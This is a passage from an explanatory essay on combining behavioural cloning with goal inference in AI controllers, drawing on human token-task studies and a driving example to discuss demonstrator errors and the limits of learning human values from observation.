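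An engineer could build the missing controller by running both a clone and an inverse learner and weighting their outputs, but using the human formula to set the weights would be risky. In the driving example, suppose the inverse learner can't distinguish between a dislike of long trips and a preference for the right-hand road. Before the roadworks, both explanations favour turning right. Afterwards they disagree, so inference gives a less clear answer, and a controller that ignores the reliability of copying would shift toward the clone, even though the roadworks have made the demonstrations out of date. A machine would need to check separately whether its situation still resembles the demonstrated ones, and perhaps be able to ask a person when neither method is reliable.

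### What the human findings mean for AI design

The human studies give engineers a reason to try such combinations, because a combination described people's choices better than either strategy alone. The studies also suggest a signal that a machine could easily compute, namely how clearly the inferred goal favours one option. The token task would be a simple first test, since a machine could play it under the same conditions as people.

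However, a model that describes people well is not necessarily a good design. In Levy and colleagues' simulations, goal inference alone earned more than either kind of copying, so people who mixed copying with goal inference may have been making mistakes. It is also uncertain whether people adjust the mixture based on reliability, so the controller is still a hypothesis to test in machines.

The token task also removes most of what makes choosing between copying and goal inference hard for machines. There are only three possible goals, and a few observed choices usually reveal the right one. Participants know each slot machine's odds, so they don't have to learn how the environment works. A bad choice doesn't affect which options they get next, so errors can't compound.

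The largest gap is that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Some AI researchers hope that machines could learn human values by observing what people do, but people forget things, act on false beliefs and give in to temptation. In the token task's worked example, the observer's conclusion depends almost entirely on what the observer assumes about errors. One unexpected choice raised the observer's belief in green from 0.5% to 100%, but would have raised it to only about 4% if the observer had allowed for a random slip on one choice in ten.

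Random slips are easier to handle than consistent errors because they average out over many observations. A driver who doesn't know about the road on the left will always turn right, and so will one who prefers the road on the right. Someone who smokes every day may enjoy it or may be trying to quit. More observations of the same behaviour can't separate these explanations, so the learner needs other evidence, such as what people know, what they say they want and what they later regret. An experiment closer to the problem of learning human values would include demonstrators with hidden, consistent biases and let observers question them. It would then test whether observers who switch between copying and inferring goals do better than those who use only one.
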